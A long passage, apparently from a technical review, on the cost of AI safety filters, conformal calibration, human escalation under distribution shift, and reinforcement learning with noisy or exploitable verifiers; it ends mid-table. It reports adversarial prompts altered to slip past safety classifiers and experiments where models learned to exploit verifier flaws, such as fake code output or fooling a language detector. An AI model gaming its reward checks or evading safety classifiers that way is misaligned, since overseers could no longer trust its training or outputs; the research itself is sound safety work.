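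The staged filter did worse on familiar prompts than either model alone. Nearly all of the drop appeared when the pattern list was added, presumably because the list blocked harmless prompts that contained suspicious phrases. Later stages can't correct an early stage's mistakes because they only see the cases it leaves undecided. The staged filter saved money but was slower than Mamba alone, taking 33 milliseconds per familiar prompt instead of 24.

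### Conformal calibration

A hand-picked band such as 0.35 to 0.65 comes with no guarantee. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from labelled examples instead. For a filter that gives probabilities to two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", it works like this:

1. Run the filter on *n* labelled cases. For each, record one minus the probability the filter gave to the right label, so that a bad mistake gets a number near 1.
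2. Choose a tolerated error rate ε, sort the numbers, and take the one at position (n+1)(1−ε), rounded up. With 999 cases and ε = 10%, this is the 900th smallest. Call it *q*.
3. For a new case, keep every label to which the filter gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one label remains, act on it. If both or neither remain, escalate.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore falls within the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the kept labels include the right one. This guarantee holds however good or bad the filter is, but a poor filter keeps both labels more often.

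If *q* is 0.7, the filter keeps any label with a probability of at least 30%. It settles a case where the two labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and escalates one where they have 60% and 40%. If *q* is 0.95, it settles only cases where one label has a probability above 95%.

The guarantee limits the error rate over all cases together, so the rate among the cases the filter decides (the selective risk) can be higher. If the filter keeps both labels on half the cases, those can't count as errors. The errors allowed on 10% of all cases could then all fall in the other half, which would make the selective risk 20%.

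The ranking argument no longer holds under distribution shift. If the filter does worse on the new cases, their numbers cluster near the top of the ranking, and the kept labels exclude the correct one more than 10% of the time. The operator can label fresh cases and recalibrate, which raises *q* and sends more cases to review. In the extreme, the filter always keeps both labels, so it never excludes the correct one but sends every case to review.

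Reweighting needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old calibration cases that resemble the new traffic, but it depends on a good estimate of that resemblance. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested it on four safety classifiers, using harmful prompts that a language model had reworded. The target was to keep the right label in 90% of cases.

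| Classifier | Right label kept, before shift | After shift | After shift, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To estimate how closely old inputs resembled new ones, Leong trained another classifier to tell them apart. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated them perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight and the calibration barely changed. This failure produces no error message. Compressing each input's internal representation to 32 numbers before the comparison helped Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on a different set of prompts, jailbreaks from public databases. The share of cases that kept the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

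Leong did not measure how often the classifiers kept both labels, so the extra compute or human review this recovery would require is unknown. Much of the improvement could come from escalating more cases. DeBERTa's result on the same jailbreaks suggests this, because reweighting took it to 98.5%, well past the 90% target. The test was also harsher than an ordinary shift, since all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful. Part of the drop in the table may simply reflect how often these classifiers miss reworded harmful prompts.

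An operator can recalibrate only after someone notices the shift. Leong used a monitor that compares a classifier's most recent scores with a stored reference and raises an alarm when their distributions differ too much. In 87% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But these runs switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only 4% of the traffic was new, the methods that could detect the change at all took over 900 prompts.

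Harmless changes can also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, all of them harmless, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. If every alarm triggers a recalibration or a wider escalation band, the operator sends extra cases for review only because users' requests have changed.

### What the escalation rate can and can't reveal

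As with the proxy certificates, a rising escalation rate can show that the classifier's confidence has responded to at least part of a shift. If accuracy falls while the rate stays flat, spending on escalation does not rise and the operator gets no warning. The filter of Majhi and colleagues responded to only part of the shift. Escalations rose tenfold, but the filter still passed most of the new attacks as clearly harmless.

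Satellite images give a starker example, though classifying them is not a safety task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on sorting satellite and aerial images into categories, with five grades of simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at grade 3 and 15% at grade 5, and almost every model became overconfident. On clear images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened.

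Some of that decline follows from the lower accuracy alone. At 84% accuracy, setting aside the best possible 10% of cases would raise accuracy on the rest by 9.3 points. At 15% accuracy it would add only 1.7 points, because most of the remaining predictions would still be wrong. Lehmann and colleagues also compared the confidence ranking with a perfect one across all possible escalation rates, using a score where 0 is perfect. The score rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at grade 3 and 0.201 at grade 5. A random ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at those accuracies. The confidence ranking was therefore much closer to random under cloud, but still better than random.

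Using clear images to adjust the models' confidence beforehand did not help under cloud. Replacing the final layer with one designed to express uncertainty roughly halved the miscalibration under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clear images. Passing grade 5 images to a person might not help much either, since cloud covers almost the whole picture.

A flat escalation rate can be harmless. On the disguised jailbreaks, the rate stayed under 4% and the staged filter did well. To tell a harmless flat rate from a dangerous one, the operator has to check a random sample of the cases that the small classifier decided without escalating. If a person checks 299 of these cases and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At five minutes per case, this takes about 25 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with no errors, or about 250 hours.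 The formula c₁ + e·c₂ doesn't include this work, which the operator has to repeat each time the inputs shift.

A system can also escalate a prompt when two different classifiers disagree about it. Leong took 49 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa rated them safe. Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 37 of them, but running it on every prompt would use up most of the compute that staging saves. Text-Moderation, which is as small as DeBERTa, flagged 46. The method is weaker against an attacker who knows about both classifiers. In a test where the attack had full access to two versions of the same classifier, it made both rate the prompt safe in 11 of 20 cases.

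### How deferral changes the reviewers

The calculations so far assume that a human reviewer's performance is fixed. Simulations of selective prediction usually do the same, assuming that people told "the model abstains" decide as they would without any model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in an online survey of 259 clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, and a model gave a separate prediction for each of the condition's three common causes. The table covers the predictions that the system would withhold, nearly all of which were wrong.

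| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than their baseline, compared with 13 points for the others, but the study was too small to test this difference formally. If content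 reviewers react the same way, they could be more likely to miss a problem in an escalated case than in one they reviewed without a filter.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods pass on rare cases far more often than other cases. On a set of chest X-rays where the rare class made up about 3% of the training images, three methods deferred 10% of all cases but 38% to 48% of the rare ones.

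They then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People got 72% of the smooth galaxies right when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Raw accuracy over all pictures was 75% with the even mix and 65% and 66% with the two lopsided ones. The mix had no significant overall effect in the paper's statistical model, probably because people did better on whichever class was rare. That improvement doesn't help an operator much, since most cases in a lopsided queue belong to the common class, on which people do worse.

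In a study by Pesenti and colleagues, people in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical ones, apparently because they expected more variety. Research on airport screening and mammography has found the opposite problem, where people miss whatever is rare. The Pesenti result shows that reviewers' accuracy can change with the mix of escalated cases, even if the number of cases stays the same. It doesn't show which error would dominate among trained reviewers of AI outputs, because the study used amateurs and a task with no safety content.

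### When the review team can't grow

Suppose the service with 10,000 cases a day has a fixed staff of one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and can handle 96 cases in that time. In the simplest queueing model, with cases arriving at random and review times varying around an average of five minutes, the average wait for a decision is 5/(1−u) minutes, where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews.

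| Escalation rate | Cases a day | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 52% | 10 minutes |
| 0.9% | 90 | 94% | 80 minutes |
| 0.95% | 95 | 99% | 8 working hours |
| 5% | 500 | over 100% | grows without limit |

From the first row to the third, the reviewer's workload less than doubles, but the wait grows almost fiftyfold. At 5%, the backlog grows by 404 cases a day and passes 2,000 within a working week.

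The operator can avoid the backlog by giving each case less than a minute, or by blocking whatever the reviewer can't reach, which also blocks harmless users. A third option is to send the reviewer only the 96 least certain cases and let the first-stage classifier decide the other 404. The escalation rate then depends on the size of the team rather than the classifier's confidence, so it stays at 0.96% however large the shift is, and costs look stable even though noise lowers the quality of the results.

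### Qualifying a system by reliability, review and cost

READY, a framework from the data company Scale AI, evaluates the model, the escalation rule and the reviewers as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from a required reliability, meaning the share of cases that the whole system gets right. If *a* is the accuracy on cases accepted without review and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that people get right, reliability is

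(1−e)·a + e·h.

As before, the cost is the price of running the model plus *e* times the price of a review. The developer uses half of the labelled cases to find the lowest-cost confidence threshold that meets the reliability target with some margin, then freezes the threshold and tests it on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the target. With the margin, 95% of the tested combinations of system and target qualified, compared with only 46% without it.

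Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI agents and 750 medical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. The audits aren't an AI safety task. Each agent gave a confidence level, and the target was 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Lower bound on reliability | Reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
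|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 72.5% | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 rank equally on accuracy, but at 10,000 cases a day and five minutes per review, GPT-5.4 would need 80 more hours of human work every day than Sonnet 5, mainly because its stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2 needed the least review but failed to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and none gave a usable threshold short of reviewing every case.

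Review rates at a single target are rough, because when an agent states few distinct confidence levels, there are few thresholds to choose from. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both overshot the 76% target by several points for this reason. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, but its nearest workable threshold overshot the target by 11 points, so it had to send 61.9% of its cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Comparing agents across a range of targets is fairer and also shows how steeply the human work grows as the target rises. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review.

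That steepness depends on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, which caps the reliability of every system at 90%. No reviewers took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues also report the minimum reviewer accuracy each system needs to qualify, and the lowest minimum for any agent is 66.1%. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were right 62% of the time on their own and 55% after the model deferred. Their task was different and the cases were hard, but with reviewers at either level of accuracy, none of the 16 agents would qualify at the chosen thresholds.

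Chatrath and colleagues note that reviewers' success may depend on which cases the threshold sends them, so the developer should measure their success on those cases. The system is also qualified only for the population its test cases came from. If that population changes materially, the developer has to run the agent on new cases with known answers and qualify the system again.

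## Training with a verifier that errs at random

Noise can raise costs during training, before anyone uses the system. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes answers to many problems, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more probable. A verifier's simplest errors are random. They don't depend on how an answer is written, so the model can't learn to provoke them the way it can learn to provoke errors that follow a pattern, which are more dangerous.

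Scores like these are one way human judgment enters training, because people write the tests and answer keys that many verifiers use. When a developer trains a model to be helpful or to avoid harm, the scores come from people's ratings or from a reward model that imitates them. More compute can make up for noise in the ratings only if the noise slows training without changing what the model finally learns. The evidence comes from code, mathematics and science questions, plus one experiment on general helpfulness, and none of it measures safety.

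### How scores become updates

Most open reasoning models learn through RLVR, usually with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
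4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rejected ones get −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

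In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each of 48 problems per training round, or about 200,000 answers over 260 rounds. People scoring these answers at two minutes each would need more than 6,600 hours, so a program or a model has to do most of the scoring.

A verifier's usefulness in this method depends mainly on J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. When the two error rates are equal, J is twice the amount by which the verifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. J is also the average difference in score between right and wrong answers, which is the only part of the verifier's judgment left after the program subtracts the group average.

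### Why random errors change the speed but not the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors affect only the rate of learning or also its "fate", the final result. They follow one problem, on which the model gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and work out how *p* changes on average:

1. Right answers score J higher than wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, σ(p), turns this into an advantage gap of J/σ(p).
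2. An update needs both right and wrong answers to compare, so its average size is proportional to p(1−p). It lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by η·p(1−p)·J/σ(p), where η is the learning rate.
3. Near 0 or 1, even a large shift in log-odds barely moves the probability. Converting the shift into a change in *p* therefore multiplies it by p(1−p) again.

So *p* falls at the rate

η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1−p)².

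All the factors except J are positive as long as *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether *p* rises or falls, and its size affects only how fast. If J is positive, *p* falls toward zero however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero, *p* has no tendency to move. If J is negative, training makes the model worse until it always answers wrongly.

According to the paper, J = 0.5 means about twice as many steps. The equation agrees for a problem that the model gets wrong half the time, if both kinds of error are equally common. (A separate equation in the paper, for the ratio of noisy to clean speed, contains 1/J where it should have J. Taken literally, it would mean that noise speeds up learning.)

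Even if its assumptions hold, the result has two limits. A problem that the model never solves has p = 1, and no number of training steps will change that. The equation also describes only the average course of training. Each real update depends on one small group of answers, so it fluctuates around that average. Rad and colleagues put the fluctuation at roughly η/√G for a group of *G* answers.

If J halves, the developer can double the number of steps to keep the same average progress, but fluctuations then build up over twice as many steps. To keep the fluctuations at their old level, the developer must also double the group size, which means four times as many answers in total. By this reasoning, the number of answers grows as 1/J², as it does in majority voting.

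### The delay grows with the target

The factor σ(p) makes the delay depend on how good the developer wants the model to be. With a perfect verifier, the scores of a nearly solved problem are almost all 1, so their standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the rare wrong answer. One wrong answer among 16 gets an advantage of −3.9. This boost speeds up the last part of learning, and after a long time *t* the share of wrong answers falls as

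p ≈ 4/(η²t²).

A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting some right answers even after the model has solved the problem. The standard deviation then never drops below σ₀ = √(FN(1−FN)), where FN is the false-negative rate. The boost disappears, and *p* falls only as

p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt).

For η = 1 and error rates of 10% in each direction, σ₀ is 0.3 and J is 0.8. With these errors, reaching p = 0.01 takes about 38 steps instead of 20, and reaching p = 0.0001 takes 3,750 instead of 200. These steps are units of the equation and don't correspond to steps in a real training run.

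The late-time formulas leave out the early part of training. Solving the full equation for a model that starts with 50% wrong answers gives slightly longer times and also covers easier targets:

| Wrong answers remaining | Steps, no errors | Steps, 10% errors of each kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 46 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 200 | about 3,770 | 19 |

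For modest targets the delay is close to 1/J, which is 1.25 here. It becomes severe only when the developer wants very few errors. Safety targets often require this, since a model that does something harmful once in a hundred requests is rarely good enough.

J alone doesn't determine the delay either. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one has a J of 0.8. By the late-time formula for this verifier, 4/(η²Jt²), reaching p = 0.0001 takes about 224 steps. A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one has the same J, but reaching the same p takes 5,000 steps.

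Verifier errors can look to a developer like slower training or like lower final quality, depending on when training stops. According to the equation, 0.25% of answers are still wrong after 40 steps if the verifier makes no errors, and about 1.2% are if it makes each kind of error 10% of the time. A comparison at that point would show lower quality for the same amount of training, even though further training would also bring the noisy run down to 0.25%.

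### Python problems at different values of J

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' results at random. Every run lasted 1,410 steps. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems with correct tests. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
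|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The experiment doesn't test the theory's other prediction, that noisy runs eventually catch up, because accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would end. At J = 0.3, the model had made 40% or 23% of the clean run's gain, and either figure could reflect slower learning or a lower final accuracy.

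The two rows with J = 0.3 also show that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their late-time formulas, but those predict the opposite. Early training explains it better. The model began with about 87% wrong answers, and when most answers are wrong, false positives add far more variation to the scores than false negatives. If every problem had p = 0.87, the equation would give initial speeds of 52% of the clean speed with false negatives only and 23% with false positives only. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. So false positives may do more harm while the model is weak, and false negatives may do more once it is nearly always right.

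The last row fits less well. At J = −0.1 the equation predicts a slow decline, at first about a fifteenth as fast as clean learning, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero. Those extra rejections would lower J further.

### Errors that hit a whole group

Plesner and colleagues varied which scores the noise flipped together. The noise flipped 10% of results in every case, either separately or in blocks. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, then measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 other problems. The "±" figures are standard deviations across runs.

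| Results flipped together | Runs | Best score | Steps to best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4 | 90.0% | 209 ± 60 |
| All tests of all 16 answers | 6 | 89.1% | 209 ± 63 |
| One test, for all 16 answers | 2 | 89.3% | 229 ± 14 |
| All tests of one answer | 2 | 86.4% | 249 ± 14 |
| One test of one answer | 2 | 85.4% | 229 ± 14 |

Errors shared by the whole group did little damage, while the same rate of errors in single answers lowered performance by 4 or 5 points. The errors here are drawn at random again each time a problem comes up, so even those shared within a group cancel over many rounds. Shared errors were harmful with judges who err together, because their errors are not redrawn in this way.

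Flipping every score in a group exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantage is (1−2*f*) times the clean one, so its direction stays the same as long as *f* is below one half. The standard deviation within the group doesn't change, so a nearly solved problem keeps its boost. The equation of Rad and colleagues then gives a delay of 1/J for every target, however strict.

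Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. If the noise flips the whole group's scores together, they are still identical, so training doesn't change the model. If each score has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, the verifier rejects at least one right answer in 81% of such groups, and training pushes the model away from the rejected answers.

The steps-to-best column is the closest these experiments come to measuring training compute, but it counts the steps to the best score rather than to a fixed quality. Another model, GLM4 9B, reached its best score after 159 steps without noise and after 59 when the noise flipped single answers. The noise did not make training faster, because the noisy run peaked at 86.6% and then declined to 83.5%, while the clean runs peaked at 90.5%. Even for Qwen3, the runs vary too much to show whether whole-group errors caused the 25% delay that J = 0.8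 predicts.

Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group errors in steps and averaged two late evaluations of each Qwen3 run. Up to 20% noise, the average score was within one point of the 89.0% reached without noise, and at 30% it was two points lower. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the title's "good enough" is a stronger claim than the data support. Narrowing such intervals takes a lot of compute, because one run takes about 64 hours on a high-end graphics processor and this comparison already used 37 runs.

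Higher noise clearly lowered the best scores, which averaged 81.7% at 40% noise and 59.9% at 50%. The model had started at 48.7%, so it improved even at 50% noise, where the test results carried no information. Plesner and colleagues did not apply the noise to a small penalty for answers without a proper code block, and the model could still learn to format its answers from this penalty alone.

At 40% noise, the share of problems the model solved on a single try fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 tries stayed at 89.4%. An operator who can recognise a working program could therefore make up the loss by generating more answers, which would shift the extra compute needed because of the noise from training to use.

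The experiment with unequal error rates couldn't show which kind of error is worse, because with whole-group errors of this type, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged. A small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, used a different training method and only one run per noise level. The best scores were 60.0% without noise and 60.3% with 30% noise.

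### Mathematics with 40% of the questions reversed

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the scores of all four answers to a randomly chosen share of the problems. With scores reversed on 40% of problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

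Lv and colleagues report that runs with less noise converged about as fast as the clean one. The theory predicts 1.25 times as many steps with 10% of questions reversed and 2.5 times as many with 30%. Part of the discrepancy may come from the optimiser, the program that turns the training signal into changes to the model. The equation assumes that a weaker signal shrinks each step in proportion. Adam, which Plesner and colleagues used in their experiments, divides each step by the recent size of the signal, which partly undoes the shrinkage.

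These runs are uncertain evidence about noise, because this model depended little on the verifier. When Lv and colleagues rewarded it only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, it reached 70.21% accuracy before its answers grew too long and accuracy fell. Correct checking added less than 6 points to that peak, and reversing the reward on 40% of the questions removed almost 4 of those points. Still, training failed when the reward was reversed on 50% of the questions, so not every reward works.

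The Qwen models' training data may also have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that training with noisy or random rewards worked on Qwen2.5 but did not transfer to the Llama and OLMo families.

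Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise in the experiments of Lv and colleagues. As Gupta and Joshi point out, its training collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues blame the model's weak reasoning, but their training method, PPO, may have contributed. PPO compares each answer with a prediction of its score rather than with other answers to the same question. If a model gets all four answers wrong and the noise reverses the question, PPO can reinforce all four. GRPO would not, because their scores are equal. A weak model gets all four answers wrong on many questions, so the random updates from reversed ones may overwhelm a training signal that is right on average.

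Lv and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the training that developers use for alignment. They trained reward models on human ratings of how helpful an answer is, then used them to train Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps. On 200 test questions, training with a reward model that agreed with people 85% of the time gave only slightly better answers than training with one at 75%, a net advantage of 4 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. Training with a reward model at 65% gave clearly worse answers. If their errors were balanced, the three reward models would have J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. But a reward model's errors depend on features of the answer, so they are not random in the theory's sense.

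### When a penalty makes the loss permanent

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It keeps the model from drifting into strange behaviour that earns reward. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, and their result that noise changes only the speed of learning depends on its absence.

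With the penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting model. Noise weakens the first pull but not the second, so the balance point moves closer to the start, and more steps won't shift it. Both Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove versions of this. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, the balance has a simple form:

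final odds of a wrong answer = starting odds × e^(−J/β).

Suppose half of the model's answers are wrong at the start and β is 0.2. Training with a perfect verifier leaves 0.7% of answers wrong, compared with 1.8% for a verifier with J = 0.8 and 18% for one with J = 0.3. The developer can lower the error rate by improving the verifier or by reducing β, though reducing β also weakens the penalty's protection.

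El Mansouri and colleagues measured much larger losses than the other studies did. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on harder competition problems from the MATH set. The figures are accuracies after ten passes through the training problems, with one run per setting.

| Model and test | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
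| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Losses across all settings ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, with the largest for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27, so J can't be the only cause. Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the most, which counts against the idea that stronger models always tolerate noise better.

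Gupta and Joshi suggest that the KL penalty could keep longer training from closing such gaps. At the weight El Mansouri and colleagues used, β = 0.01, the theory predicts hardly any permanent loss. With J = 0.1, the formula divides the odds of a wrong answer by about 22,000, so a problem that starts at 50% wrong would end at roughly 0.005%. The formula assumes that training reaches equilibrium on each problem, and accuracy on new problems can stay lower for other reasons. But a penalty this weak is unlikely to explain a loss of 30 points.

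The training set-up is a more likely cause of the accuracy loss. El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. In a separate 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0% at J = 0.7 and from 41.8% to 48.5% at J = 0.3. They didn't report a run with clipping and an error-free verifier, so the share of the loss that clipping would prevent is unknown.

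Results from their proposed correction support the same conclusion. The correction rescales the scores using the verifier's error rates, which the developer has to know or estimate. In Dr. GRPO, this means multiplying every advantage by 1/J, which restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty without adding any steps. At J = 0.7, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, well above the 65.7% of the uncorrected clean run. The clean run had evidently not reached the model's best achievable accuracy, so the gap between it and the noisy runs can't be taken as a permanent effect of noise. For Qwen3-4B, the correction recovered less than half of the lost accuracy at the same J. Training both the clean and the noisy runs until they level off, with clipping and several values of β, would show how much of the remaining loss is due to slower learning.

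## Training with verifier errors that a model can learn to exploit

Longer training can make up for random verifier errors because a model can't learn to cause them. But a verifier may also err whenever an answer has some feature, such as a certain word, format or length. Suppose a verifier that checks answers for harm accepts every answer that contains a disclaimer. A model that sometimes writes disclaimers earns more reward when it does, so training makes them more common, including in harmful answers. The verifier therefore errs more often as training continues.

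In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question and on what the answer contains. The rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, while the rate of systematic errors changes as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

A model that can learn to exploit a verifier's errors may never reach the chosen quality, however many steps it trains for, so a cost curve for training may not exist. The main experiments on such errors use arithmetic, mathematics, code and database queries, not safety tasks.

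### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can always check such answers, so they could introduce one error at a time into a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. Each run had 500 steps, and in each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems, or 128,000 answers per run. The table gives accuracy on 500 separate problems after training.

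| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
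| Accepts anything with a certain word from programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right at the sampling setting used in training. The programming word therefore caused them to lose nearly all their initial ability.

The theory of random errors doesn't predict this collapse. It predicts that a model gets worse only when J is negative, and J can't fall below zero here because a verifier with this error accepts every right answer. But the theory treats all wrong answers alike, whereas here one kind always earned the reward. The models learned to write something resembling program code and then state an arbitrary number as its output. Since this earned the same reward as a right answer, training no longer favored correct calculation.

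The near-miss error in the fifth row stopped the model from improving but did not undo its earlier gains. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all answers got the same score and gave the model nothing to learn from. The model kept giving answers close to the right number, as it had already learned to do.

Models keep some of their ability after such a plateau. Given 16 tries per problem, the Qwen model trained with the polite opening solved 90.0% of problems at least once, and the cleanly trained one solved 91.0%. For OLMo, the figures were 82.6% and 96.2%. Generating more answers could again recover much of the loss, but a developer with a check good enough to pick out the right ones would probably have used it in training, unless it was too expensive to run on 128,000 answers.

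Systematic rejections did much less harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. Accuracy doesn't show that the answers had become less useful to English-speaking readers.

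### Which errors take hold

Whether a model exploits an error depends partly on how often it already produces the trigger. It also depends on whether the triggered answers tend to be right. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain t.

The true advantage is the one a perfect verifier would give. C is positive when answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same problems, and negative when they are right less often.

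To test the idea, the team made 51 different three-word phrases into triggers and trained a model on each for up to 300 steps. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
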